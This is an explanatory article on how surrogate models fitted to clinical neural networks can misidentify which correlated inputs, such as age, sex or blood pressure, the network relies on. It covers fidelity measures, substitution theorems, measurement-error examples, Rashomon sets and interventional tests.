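# Whether Surrogate Explanations Reveal Which Correlated Inputs a Clinical Network Uses

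## What a surrogate explanation is and what it means to use an input

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that an analyst fits to the outputs of a complex predictive model and reads in its place. The complex model is usually a neural network, a long chain of numerical operations with thousands or millions of adjustable weights, too many for anyone to read. The simple one is typically a short decision tree or a regression equation with a few terms. Surrogates appeal to hospitals and medical researchers who want to know why a network rates one patient as high risk and another as low, because a tree that splits on age and blood pressure seems to show the reason.

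How well a surrogate explains a network depends partly on the data. In cardiovascular medicine, age, sex, blood pressure and electrocardiogram measurements tend to be correlated. A decision tree that splits on blood pressure can therefore reproduce most of the outputs of a network that uses age, and someone who took the tree as an explanation would be wrong about which input the network uses.

### How an analyst makes one

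The analyst runs a trained network on each patient in a set and records the output, say a risk of 23 percent. Next, the analyst fits the simple model to those outputs, with the patients' measurements as predictors. The analyst then reads off the variables on which the tree splits, or those with sizeable coefficients in the regression. The procedure is not specific to medicine, and the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* sets out the same steps for pricing car insurance.

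Unlike an ordinary risk score, which models disease, a surrogate models another model. It is fitted to the network's predictions without using the patients' real diagnoses, so a surrogate that closely copies a bad network is still a good surrogate. A global surrogate approximates the network's behaviour over a whole population, while a local one approximates it only for inputs close to a single patient's. The popular method LIME fits local surrogates. SHAP, which is often used alongside LIME, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

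In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an early version of the global method, and tested it on heart disease data from 303 patients in Cleveland. The data had 13 features, including age, sex and resting blood pressure. The network labelled every training patient, and TREPAN grew a tree to match those labels. Because a network will produce an output for any input, TREPAN also invented extra patients and had the network label them. It drew each feature of an invented patient independently from that feature's distribution, so age and blood pressure were not correlated as they are in real patients. On patients held back for testing, the tree agreed with the network 94.1 percent of the time. It diagnosed 81.8 percent of them correctly, compared with 84.5 percent for the network and 71.0 percent for a conventional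 tree grown directly on the diagnoses.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, applied a similar idea to diabetes, but explained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) rather than a neural network. The forest's inputs were 384 features, covering diagnosis codes, prescriptions and demographics, for 578 patients of one healthcare provider. They, too, generated new patients for the forest to label, and extracted a tree of 31 nodes. They claimed that so long as the tree approximates the model well, it "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model".

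Reading off the variables assumes that inputs appearing high and often in the tree matter a great deal in the complex model. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, states this assumption, warns that few theoretical guarantees support it, and tells practitioners always to report how closely the tree fits. The tree can also change from one run to the next. When Bastani and colleagues repeated the extraction ten times for the diabetes model, with 2,000 generated samples for each split, two trees had the same variable and threshold at only 52 percent of corresponding nodes on average. Ten times as many samples raised the figure to 67 percent. The older method they compared it with reached only 25 percent, but an analyst who ran the newer procedure once would still have read off a number of splits that a second run would have changed.

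### Fidelity

The standard check on a surrogate is its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the network's on a stated set of cases. For numerical scores the usual measure is R-squared. Write $f(x_i)$ for the network's output on patient $i$, $g(x_i)$ for the surrogate's, and $\bar f$ for the network's average output over all $n$ patients:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-\bar f\right)^2}$$

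The score is 1 minus the share of the total variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate misses. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that gives every patient the network's average output scores 0.

Where the network sorts patients into classes, such as high and low risk, the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of patients whom both models put in the same class:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\right]$$

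Here $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the two classes match and 0 when they differ. Suppose a network gives four patients risks of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and a surrogate gives them 12, 18, 22 and 38 percent. The surrogate's squared errors add up to 76, and the squared deviations of the network's risks from their mean add up to 500, so R-squared is about 0.85. If doctors treat anyone above 25 percent, the two models disagree about the third patient and the agreement rate is 75 percent.

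Agreement rates overstate how well a surrogate matches a network when one class is rare. If the network flags 12 patients in 100, a surrogate that flags nobody still agrees with it on 88. Bastani and colleagues therefore had good reason to report the F1 score for two-class problems, because it does not count agreement on patients whom neither model flags.

There is no accepted threshold for how high fidelity must be. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019), whose test data included critical-care and HIV patients, reports average agreement of 89 percent between deep models and their trees, and calls such a tree "trustworthy as an explanatory tool in most cases". That judgment is reasonable if the tree is only meant to predict the deep model's outputs, but the 89 percent doesn't show whether the two models use the same inputs.

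What fidelity tells us depends on which cases are used to measure it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes complete fidelity, which covers every possible combination of inputs, from fidelity on a finite set of points. A surrogate with complete fidelity would respond to every change of every input exactly as the network does, so its variables could hardly mislead us about which inputs the network uses. Such surrogates exist for some models, and the survey cites a method that compiles a random forest into one equivalent tree. But it also cites a proof that even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard, so in practice no known method is fast on all large cases. In clinical work, fidelity almost always means agreement on a finite sample of patients, whose inputs are correlated as they are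 in the clinic.

### Two clinical settings

Some clinical networks, including the Cleveland network, take tabular data as input. Each row is a patient, with entries such as age 67, female, and systolic pressure 148, and each column, such as age, is one input. The surrogate takes the same columns as the network, so an analyst can at least ask whether both models depend on a given column.

Other networks read a raw signal, such as the voltages of an electrocardiogram (ECG, the electrical tracing of the heartbeat) or the pixels of a retinal photograph. The surrogate needs variables that a person can understand, so the analyst fits it to named measures such as heart rate and the lengths of the intervals between waves, or the width of the retinal vessels, perhaps with age and sex from the medical record. The network received none of these as inputs. If the surrogate gives weight to vessel width,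 this can mean at most that the network computes something like vessel width from the pixels.

A network can certainly compute something like age from a retinal photograph. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. On 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, the age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years if everyone were assigned the average age. R-squared was 0.74 for age and 0.36 for systolic blood pressure. For sex, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network ranks a random man and a random woman in the right order, was 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Prenner (2024), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs*,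 later reached an R-squared of 0.81 for age and 0.39 for systolic blood pressure, also on UK Biobank images, by sharpening the contrast and combining images of both eyes.

The ECG reveals age less precisely. Panthalanickal Vijayakumar, Wilsgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Electrocardiogram derived heart age models agreement, accuracy and predictive ability*, ran three existing networks on the tracings of 7,108 people in Tromsø, Norway. On average, the estimates were off by 6.4 to 7.8 years, and all three networks underestimated age by several years. The estimates still ranked people by age fairly well, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.73.

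Researchers trained all of these networks to estimate age. Their success proves that the signal contains information about age, but not that a network trained to detect heart failure picks it up.

### Why the measures move together

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. When a straight line is used to predict one quantity from the other, R-squared is the square of the correlation. One of the Tromsø networks produced age estimates that had a correlation of 0.72 with real age, so its estimates account for about half the variation in real age.

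Much of the correlation among cardiovascular measures has a physical cause. As people age, their large arteries stiffen, which raises systolic pressure, and conduction in the heart slows, which lengthens some ECG intervals. Sex also affects these measures, through heart size, hormones and other factors. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* reports an AUC of 0.947 for classifying sex from ECGs in a data set of 124,415 adults. The effects of age and sex also overlap. In 29,408 normal ECGs from people aged up to 21, *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* found that the larger changes with age often masked the subtle differences between the sexes, and its models had to learn to classify sex separately within each age group.

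Retinal images pose the same difficulty. Poplin and colleagues note that the width, branching and twisting of the retinal vessels may reflect the state of the whole circulation. When they produced heat maps of the image regions that mattered for each prediction, ophthalmologists found the vessels highlighted for age, smoking and systolic pressure. The maps are only indirect evidence, because they came from smaller networks trained for the purpose and not from the networks that produced the main results. But they suggest that the same vessels carry information about several variables that a surrogate would have to tell apart.

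### Correlation, encoding and reliance

"The network uses age" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest claim is that the output correlates with age. An ECG network might give a 78-year-old woman a 30 percent risk of heart failure and her 45-year-old daughter 4 percent, with older patients scoring higher throughout the hospital. This would happen even if the network responded only to a broadened main spike in the tracing, because broad spikes are more common in old age. The correlation depends on the patients as well as the outputs, and it would appear for almost any competent predictor of heart disease.

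The network encodes age if someone can recover age from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between the tracing and the risk score. Suppose a researcher records the activations for a 61-year-old man's tracing and gives them to a probe, a small second model trained on other patients to estimate age from activations. The probe returns 60. Here the network encodes age, but this doesn't show whether the risk score depends on that information.

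Encoding is very common. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) examined three image encoders, networks that turn a chest X-ray into a list of numbers for other models to use. On one large collection of X-rays, linear probes recovered age with AUCs from 0.78 to 0.90 and sex with AUCs from 0.89 to 1.00. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) notes that researchers recover such information even from networks not trained to predict it, and that removing it can also remove features the task needs. This suggests that encoding can arise innocently, as it would in a network that measured only the stiffness of arteries, which tracks age. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue slides, rightly distinguishes encoding from use. Being able to predict demographics from a slide identifies where a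 clinical model could be using them, but establishing whether it does requires a direct test.

Most people who say a network uses an input mean that it relies on that input. A network relies on an input if its output changes when that input changes and everything else stays fixed. Suppose a network that takes tabular data gives a 70-year-old man a score of 18 percent. The analyst changes his age to 50, leaves his blood pressure, cholesterol and all other entries alone, and runs the network again. If the score drops to 11 percent, the network relies on age for this man. If it stays at 18 percent, the network does not rely on age for him, but it might for another patient. For example, a network can give weight to age only when cholesterol is high.

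An ECG has no age entry to alter. The equivalent is to change the network's internal estimate of age while holding the rest of its computation fixed, which is much harder to do cleanly. Even in a table, setting a frail 90-year-old's age to 25 creates an off-distribution input, a combination of values that rarely or never occurs in real patients. An analyst may learn little from the network's response about how it treats actual patients.

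The retinal work shows how much these claims can differ. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict heart attacks and other major cardiac events within five years. It reached an AUC of 0.70 from the photograph alone, while the patient's age alone gave 0.66, with wide and overlapping margins of error. A network that did little more than estimate age from the retina could have scored about as well, as could one that detected real vascular damage and did not depend on age at all, so we can't tell from the AUCs which kind of network they trained.

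### Substitution

Substitution occurs when a surrogate gives weight to one variable where the network relies on another that is correlated with it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) say that when features are correlated, an explanation can reach high fidelity using entirely different features from the model's, and they prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity. Their result undercuts the claim that a tree closely matching the network mirrors its computation, which Osbert Bastani had co-written about three years earlier.

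The earlier paper has some evidence in the tree's favour. Bastani and colleagues compared the tree's answers with the forest's on four questions about the diabetes model. Each question asked either for a prediction, such as whether patients aged 41 or over count as high risk, or for the effect of a change, such as whether a smoker's predicted risk would fall if he stopped smoking. For a prediction, they took the class that the forest gave most often to patients of that kind. They ran the forest with the entry altered, which is a test of reliance, only for the effect of a change. All four answers matched. Four questions about one model are very little evidence, but the matches are a reason to check for substitution in each case rather than assume it.

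Substitution also differs from a fault in the network. The diabetes tree had a branch in which patients over 50 with high cholesterol counted as low risk if their records showed a fungal nail infection or one of several other unrelated complaints. A physician suggested that these diagnoses marked people who had seen a doctor recently and might have received preventive advice. The forest did contain this pattern, so the surrogate was correct about the forest. The fault was in the forest, which relied on a shortcut, meaning a correlated cue used in place of signs of the disease. In substitution, the surrogate is wrong about the network, and a reader who trusts it may miss a shortcut of this sort.

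A surrogate that uses a different input from the network will first mislead clinicians about discordant patients, in whom two usually correlated variables disagree. Suppose a network scores patients by age and its surrogate scores them by systolic pressure. The two agree on a 75-year-old with a pressure of 160. For an 80-year-old with a pressure of 112, the surrogate gives a low risk and the network a high one, and a doctor who has learned the surrogate's rule will think the network has malfunctioned. The same doctor may expect a hypertensive patient's score to fall once drugs lower the pressure, but the network's score will not change because it depends on age.

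In networks that read signals, "age" can mean either the patient's real age or the age the signal suggests. In the Tromsø study, the gap between ECG age and real age had a standard deviation of more than seven years, and it was not all noise. For one of the three networks, each standard deviation increase in apparent age relative to real age went with a 36 percent higher rate of heart attack, after Panthalanickal Vijayakumar and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. For another, the increase was 17 percent, but the data were also compatible with no increase. *Prediction of Atrial Fibrillation Risk Through the Integration of Genetic Information* derives a similar gap from the ECG, along with the probability that the sex predicted from the tracing differs from the recorded one. A surrogate that includes only date of birth and recorded sex has no variable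 for how old or how male a heart looks on the ECG. If the network relies on either, the surrogate will have to attribute that influence to the variables it does have.

Substitution can also hide the use of sex. An auditor checking whether a network treats men and women differently may see a surrogate that uses height and ECG voltages but not sex, and approve a network that relies heavily on sex. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed how persuasive such an omission can be in a study of bail decisions. They built a classifier that used race and gender, then deliberately searched for a high-fidelity explanation that left both out. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw that explanation than when they saw the classifier itself. A hospital analyst could make the same kind of omission unintentionally, since an ordinary fitting procedure will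 select height instead of sex whenever height fits the outputs slightly better.

This also matters to researchers who use networks to look for new biology. A surrogate fitted to a retinal network might give most of its weight to narrow vessels. If the network had in fact estimated the patient's age, from the vessels or from another part of the eye, the finding is that older people have more heart attacks, not that narrow vessels are a new warning sign of heart disease.

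## Why matching a network's outputs does not identify its inputs

Substituting one input for another requires the two to be correlated, but correlation alone does not make an ordinary regression choose the wrong one. In one ideal case, the regression recovers the network's true weights even when the inputs are strongly correlated, so it matters which properties of real data prevent this.

### Two identical inputs

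In the extreme case, two columns of the data always hold the same value. Lakkaraju and Bastani use this case to prove their Theorem 3.1, which states that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be "potentially misleading", meaning that the features it lists would lead a user to the wrong verdict on whether to trust the model. In the proof, the first input, $x_1$, follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the second, $x_2$, is an exact copy of it. The network $B$ applies a threshold to one input and the surrogate $E$ applies the same threshold to the other:

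$$B(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{I}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{I}[x_1\ge 0]$$

$L(E,B)$ is the share of the population on which the two models disagree, so fidelity is $1-L(E,B)$. Every patient has $x_1=x_2$, so the models agree on every patient and $L(E,B)=0$. In the theorem, users would object to the feature $x_2$ and welcome $x_1$, so the surrogate makes an objectionable network look acceptable.

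The two models are still different functions. For an input with $x_1=-1$ and $x_2=1$, the network outputs 1 and the surrogate outputs 0. No patient has that combination, so testing the models on more patients would not reveal the difference.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation can never have perfect fidelity, because a completely faithful one would be the original model. This is true of complete fidelity, but a different model can still match the network's outputs on every patient in a sample. The theorem does support her more important point, that an explanation can substitute other inputs for the ones the network uses.

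Exact duplicates among clinical inputs are rare, and some are harmless. If a hospital collected all its records in one year, year of birth gives almost the same information as age, so a surrogate that lists one instead of the other does not mislead anyone.

### Inputs that other inputs can reconstruct

Theorem 3.2 covers the more realistic case in which the other inputs together contain enough information to reconstruct the missing one. Suppose a network $B$ uses sex, and the analyst wants a surrogate that leaves sex out. The theorem bounds the resulting loss of fidelity using two quantities.

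The restriction error is the disagreement between the network and $B_+$, the best model of any complexity that does not use sex:

$$\epsilon_R=L(B_+,B)$$

It is small if height, ECG voltages and the rest of the record reveal sex well enough for $B_+$ to imitate the network. The acceptable relative error concerns simple models. Let $E'$ be the best surrogate for $B_+$, and $E_+$ the best surrogate for $B_+$ that leaves sex out. Then

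$$\epsilon_A=L(E_+,B_+)-L(E',B_+)\ge 0$$

Since $B_+$ does not use sex, leaving sex out of its surrogate should cost little. (The paper prints this difference in the opposite order, which would make it negative, and some steps of its printed proof also run the wrong way. The theorem itself holds.)

Now let $E$ be the best surrogate for the original network, with or without sex. If two models disagree about a patient, any third model must disagree with at least one of them, so disagreement rates obey the triangle inequality. This gives

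$$\begin{aligned}L(E_+,B)&\le L(E_+,B_+)+\epsilon_R\\&=L(E',B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R\\&\le L(E,B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R\\&\le L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A\end{aligned}$$

The third line holds because $E'$ is the best surrogate for $B_+$ and so fits it at least as well as $E$ does. If the final sum is no more than the disagreement a user will tolerate, $E_+$ passes as an explanation.

For example, suppose the best surrogate disagrees with the network on 3 percent of patients, the restriction error is 2 percent and the acceptable relative error is 1 percent. The bound on disagreement is then $3+2\times2+1=8$ percent, so some surrogate that does not use sex as an input agrees with the network on at least 92 percent of patients. A hospital that required 90 percent agreement would accept it.

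The theorem proves that such a surrogate exists, but it does not show that an analyst will find it by accident. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately searched for theirs in the bail study, and the best unrestricted surrogate may well use sex as an input.

### When ordinary fitting chooses the wrong input

Take the most favourable case. The network is a weighted sum of two inputs, $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the surrogate has the same form, $g=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$. Both inputs are standardised, meaning that the analyst has rescaled them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. Write $d_1=w_1-b_1$ and $d_2=w_2-b_2$ for the errors in the weights. The mean squared difference between the two models is

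$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-g)^2\right]=d_1^2+d_2^2+2\rho\,d_1d_2\;\ge\;(1-|\rho|)\left(d_1^2+d_2^2\right)$$

Unless the correlation is perfect, this is zero only when both errors are zero. Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared error, so it recovers the network's true weights even at a correlation of 0.95. It also doesn't need many patients, because a network's outputs, unlike diagnoses, contain no random noise.

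When the correlation between two inputs is below 1, a surrogate substitutes one for the other only if there is another problem. The surrogate may lack an input that the network uses, or have only an inaccurate measurement of it. The analyst may have limited the number of variables, chosen a surrogate of the wrong mathematical form, or used too few patients.

More data can cure the shortage of patients. If the surrogate has more weights than there are patients, many different sets of weights match every output exactly. With more patients than weights, chance can still decide between two correlated inputs when the surrogate misses part of the network's behaviour, because the part it misses acts like noise. The variance of each estimated weight is then roughly proportional to

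$$\frac{1}{n(1-\rho^2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients. Compared with uncorrelated inputs, a correlation of 0.8 multiplies the variance by 2.8 and a correlation of 0.95 multiplies it by about 10.

Fitting a surrogate to more patients does not help if it lacks an input that the network uses. If the network outputs standardised blood pressure and the surrogate's only input is standardised age, which has a correlation of 0.8 with pressure, least squares gives age a weight of 0.8 and R-squared is 0.64. Age gets this weight, although the network does not use it, because the surrogate has no other input that could represent the influence of pressure. Surrogates for ECG and retinal networks are particularly prone to this error.

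A surrogate limited to a few variables can substitute a correlated variable for those the network uses, even when all the network's inputs are available and measured exactly. Suppose a network outputs the sum of standardised systolic pressure and standardised arterial stiffness. Each has a correlation of 0.8 with age, and their correlation with each other is 0.5. A regression on all three variables correctly gives age a weight of zero. If the analyst allows only one variable, age yields an R-squared of 0.85, while pressure or stiffness yields 0.75, because age is strongly correlated with both inputs. If the three measures follow a joint normal distribution, a decision tree will make its first split on age for the same reason.

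The lasso, a popular form of regression that penalizes weights in proportion to their total size, also gives age some weight in this example, however small the penalty. The penalty shrinks the two correct weights, which worsens the fit. Giving age a small weight recovers some of that fit and adds less to the penalty than restoring the correct weights would.

A surrogate of the wrong form can do worse. Suppose a network gives patients a risk of 40 percent if their systolic pressure is above 150 and 10 percent otherwise. A third of the patients have a pressure of 120, a third 140 and a third 160. Those in the two lower groups are all 55 years old, and those in the highest group are all 75, which makes the correlation between age and pressure 0.87. No straight line in pressure can reproduce the jump at 150, but the formula

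$$10+1.5\times(\text{age}-55)$$

gives all three groups exactly the right score. A linear regression on both variables puts all the weight on age and none on pressure, with an R-squared of 1, although the network uses only pressure.

That result depends on the pattern of the correlation as well as its strength. If age and pressure followed a joint normal distribution, least squares would give age no weight, however nonlinear the network's response to pressure was, because the part of age that pressure does not predict would be independent of pressure and so of the network's output. Real measures are seldom exactly normal, so an analyst can't count on this. Rudin suspects that assuming the wrong functional form misled journalists at ProPublica, who fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a criminal risk score, and concluded from the model's weight on race that the score depended on race. COMPAS appears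 to be nonlinear, so the weight could have come from the score's use of age and criminal history.

### A noisy blood pressure reading

Measurement error leads to substitution, and the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a retinal network outputs only a patient's usual systolic pressure, $S$. The surrogate's inputs are age, $A$, and a single cuff reading, $M$, which differs from the usual pressure because pressure fluctuates and cuffs are imperfect. $S$ and $A$ are standardised and have a correlation of 0.8. The reading is $M=S+u$, where the error $u$ has variance 0.25 and is unrelated to $A$ or $S$.

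The reading then has a variance of 1.25, a covariance of 0.8 with age and a covariance of 1 with the network's output. The least-squares weights, $b_M$ on the reading and $b_A$ on age, satisfy

$$1.25\,b_M+0.8\,b_A=1,\qquad 0.8\,b_M+b_A=0.8$$

which gives

$$b_M=\frac{0.36}{0.61}\approx0.59,\qquad b_A=\frac{0.20}{0.61}\approx0.33$$

R-squared is each weight times that input's covariance with the output, added together:

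$$R^2=b_M\times1+b_A\times0.8\approx0.85$$

If the analyst leaves age out, the weight on the reading is $1/1.25=0.80$ and R-squared is also 0.80. This surrogate correctly describes the network, which uses only pressure. But the surrogate with age has higher fidelity, so an analyst who chose between them on fidelity would wrongly report that the network uses age.

The weight on age makes statistical sense because a high reading in an old patient probably reflects high usual pressure, while the same reading in a young patient is more likely to be a fluke. A model that estimates usual pressure from one reading should therefore take age into account. The network in this example doesn't need to make that estimate because it obtains the usual pressure from the image.

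For any correlation $\rho$ and error variance $\sigma^2$, the weights are

$$b_M=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2},\qquad b_A=\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2}$$

The weight on age is zero when the reading is perfect ($\sigma^2=0$). It is also zero when $\rho=0$, so refitting on patients whose age and pressure are uncorrelated would reveal the mistake. At a correlation of 0.8, age gets as much weight as the reading once the error variance reaches 0.45. If the correlation rises to 0.9, age gets more weight than the reading even at the original error variance of 0.25.

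Controlling for the cuff reading does not remove age's apparent contribution to the network's output. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, a simulation study of unreliable measurements, gives a formula for the partial correlation between two variables after adjustment for a third. This partial correlation depends on the third variable's reliability, the share of its variance that is not error. With the cuff reading's reliability of 0.8, the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.51 between age and the network's output. It would be zero if the reading were perfectly reliable.

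Adding more patients makes the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it. The standard error of age's weight (its typical sampling error) is about 0.055 with 100 patients, so the weight is six standard errors from zero, and this rises to sixty with 10,000 patients.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that this problem is general. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat drove both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. When they adjusted for the true temperature, the association between sales and deaths disappeared. When they adjusted instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, a partial correlation of 0.33 remained. Adjusting for the ratings left a statistically significant association in 92 percent of 10,000 repetitions.

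The chance of a false finding rose with sample size. It was 9 percent in a study of 300 people with correlations of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.8, compared with the 5 percent researchers normally accept. With 30,000 people it was 25 percent, even though the correlations were only 0.2. These rates come from regressions on real outcomes, which contain a lot of noise. Because a network's outputs contain none, false findings in a surrogate will tend to reach significance with fewer patients.

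Nutrition researchers have the same difficulty when they test whether energy intake is associated with blood pressure after controlling for sodium intake, an example in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*. They have only self-reports of what people ate. Someone studying a network is better placed, because they can change its inputs and run it again.

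### Surrogates that fit equally well

An analyst might reasonably accept an R-squared of 0.80, which many surrogates reach. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind that fit about equally well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting how much the models in this set differ in their use of a variable, rather than describing only the best model.

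They define the set relative to a reference model. For surrogates, let $\mathcal{G}$ be all the candidates of some kind, such as linear regressions, and let $e(g)$ be the expected squared difference between surrogate $g$ and the network. If $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference surrogate and $\epsilon$ is the extra error that the analyst will tolerate, the Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\left\{g\in\mathcal{G}:\;e(g)\le e(g_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\right\}$$

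To measure how much one surrogate depends on a variable such as age, the analyst scrambles that column, giving each patient the age of another patient chosen at random, and sees how far the error grows:

$$MR(g)=\frac{e_{\text{scrambled}}(g)}{e(g)}$$

Fisher and colleagues call this ratio model reliance. A value of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the Rashomon set:

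$$\left[\min_{g\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)}MR(g),\;\max_{g\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)}MR(g)\right]$$

The ratio describes how much a surrogate's accuracy depends on age, but it does not directly measure whether the network's output would change if age changed.

For linear models they derive a formula for the ratio from the weights and covariances. In the cuff example it reduces to

$$MR=1+\frac{1.6\,b_A(1-b_M)}{e}$$

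where $e$ is the surrogate's error, equal here to $1-R^2$. It gives very different answers for surrogates of similar fidelity:

| Surrogate | Weight on reading | Weight on age | R-squared | Model reliance on age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Best fit | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| Most dependent on age | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 4.4 |

Among linear surrogates with an R-squared of at least 0.80, model class reliance on age therefore runs from 1.0 to 4.4. One surrogate can ignore age while another with the same fidelity gives it twice the weight of the reading. The width of this range is a sign that fidelity has not established which input the network uses. Fisher and colleagues expect wide ranges when inputs are highly correlated, since a model can predict well using either one.

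A narrower range is not always better evidence about the network. If the analyst requires an R-squared of at least 0.84, the range shrinks to between about 1.5 and 3.6, and every remaining surrogate gives weight to age. This does not show that the network uses age, because the stricter standard excludes all the surrogates that rely on the reading alone, which are the only ones that ignore age.

Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to study how much COMPAS might depend on race. They stated that they were assuming the class contains at least one well-performing model that relies on the variable as much as the unknown model does. That assumption fails here. In the cuff example, no surrogate can meet the stricter standard without using age, because usual pressure is not among the available inputs.

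The range is practical to compute for simple surrogates. Fisher and colleagues give efficient methods for linear regressions and some more flexible models, but computing the range for a class of neural networks remains an open problem.

### Observational and interventional queries

Theorem 3.1 and the cuff example both lead to a wrong account of the network, but for different reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to distinguish those reasons. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. A standard analysis, without correction for the number of tests, identified regions of the salmon's brain as predictors of emotional situations. The paper argues that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar false discoveries, and that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates.

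In its framework, every explanation is a surrogate for a stated set of questions, or queries, about the network. An explanation task has three parts: a distribution $\mu$ of queries, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible surrogates, and a measure $D$ of how far a surrogate's answer is from the network's. For a surrogate $h$, the expected error is

$$L_\mu(h)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\left(q(\text{network}),\,q(h)\right)\right]$$

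The task is identifiable if only one admissible surrogate has the lowest expected error, apart from differences the analyst has agreed in advance to ignore. In ordinary surrogate fitting, the analyst queries the network for its output on each patient, the admissible surrogates are short trees or regressions, and the error measure is squared error or disagreement with the network.

The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. Estimation error is variation from one run or sample to the next, as when Bastani and colleagues repeated the extraction and the splits in their diabetes trees changed. Misspecification means that even the best admissible surrogate fits poorly. Non-identifiability means that incompatible surrogates fit equally well. In the fourth failure, the claim doesn't match the quantity measured, as when an analyst measures fidelity but reports which inputs the network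 uses.

Theorem 3.1 is a clear case of non-identifiability, since the two threshold rules tie exactly. The cuff example is identifiable, because least squares has a single best answer that the analyst can find with enough data. That answer misleads because no admissible surrogate includes usual pressure, a form of misspecification, and because the analyst treats a weight useful for prediction as evidence of what the network relies on. An analyst who chose the wrong task could therefore be misled even after proving that the task is identifiable.

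Observational queries, which concern patients as they are, leave more answers open than interventional queries, which concern what the network would do if someone changed part of it or its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a tiny network. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The candidate explanations are that the output comes from $h_1$, from $h_2$, from both or from neither. The analyst tests each explanation by switching off the units it leaves out.

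If we compare only the outputs for each $X$, three of the four explanations match the network perfectly: $h_1$ alone, $h_2$ alone, and both together. Preferring the simplest explanation still leaves a tie between the two single units, which are interchangeable. If we set $X=0$ and force $h_2$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only $h_1$ predicts 0. Forcing $h_1$ to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only $h_2$ in the same way, leaving only the explanation with both units.

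The same approach resolves the ambiguity in Theorem 3.1. An analyst can run the network with $x_1=-1$ and $x_2=1$ and see that it follows $x_2$. When some admissible surrogate can answer every query exactly, adding queries can rule out perfect surrogates but cannot create new ones. This is the main theoretical reason to expect experiments on a network to reveal more about which inputs it uses than a closer fit to its outputs would.

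*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends restricting which surrogates are admissible, for instance by favouring simple ones, when too many fit the observations. This is risky for correlated clinical data, because limiting the number of variables made age replace pressure and stiffness in the earlier example. If several surrogates still fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them rather than choosing one, which is sensible and would take most analysts little effort.

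Interventions can fail too, as the paper acknowledges. A network may have redundant pathways, each sufficient to produce the output, so disabling one changes nothing. Suppose a network flags anyone who is over 70 or has a systolic blood pressure above 150, and an analyst tests it on a 75-year-old with a pressure of 165. If the analyst lowers only the age to 50, the network still flags the patient. The same happens if the analyst lowers only the pressure to 120. These two tests suggest that the network relies on neither input, although it relies on both. The flag disappears only when the analyst lowers both together.

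That mistake is easy to avoid with two known inputs but harder to avoid in a large network, where redundant pathways may operate for only some patients and the analyst does not know in advance which combination of changes will reveal them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls finding the right set of interventions an open problem.

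## How importance scores divide credit between correlated inputs

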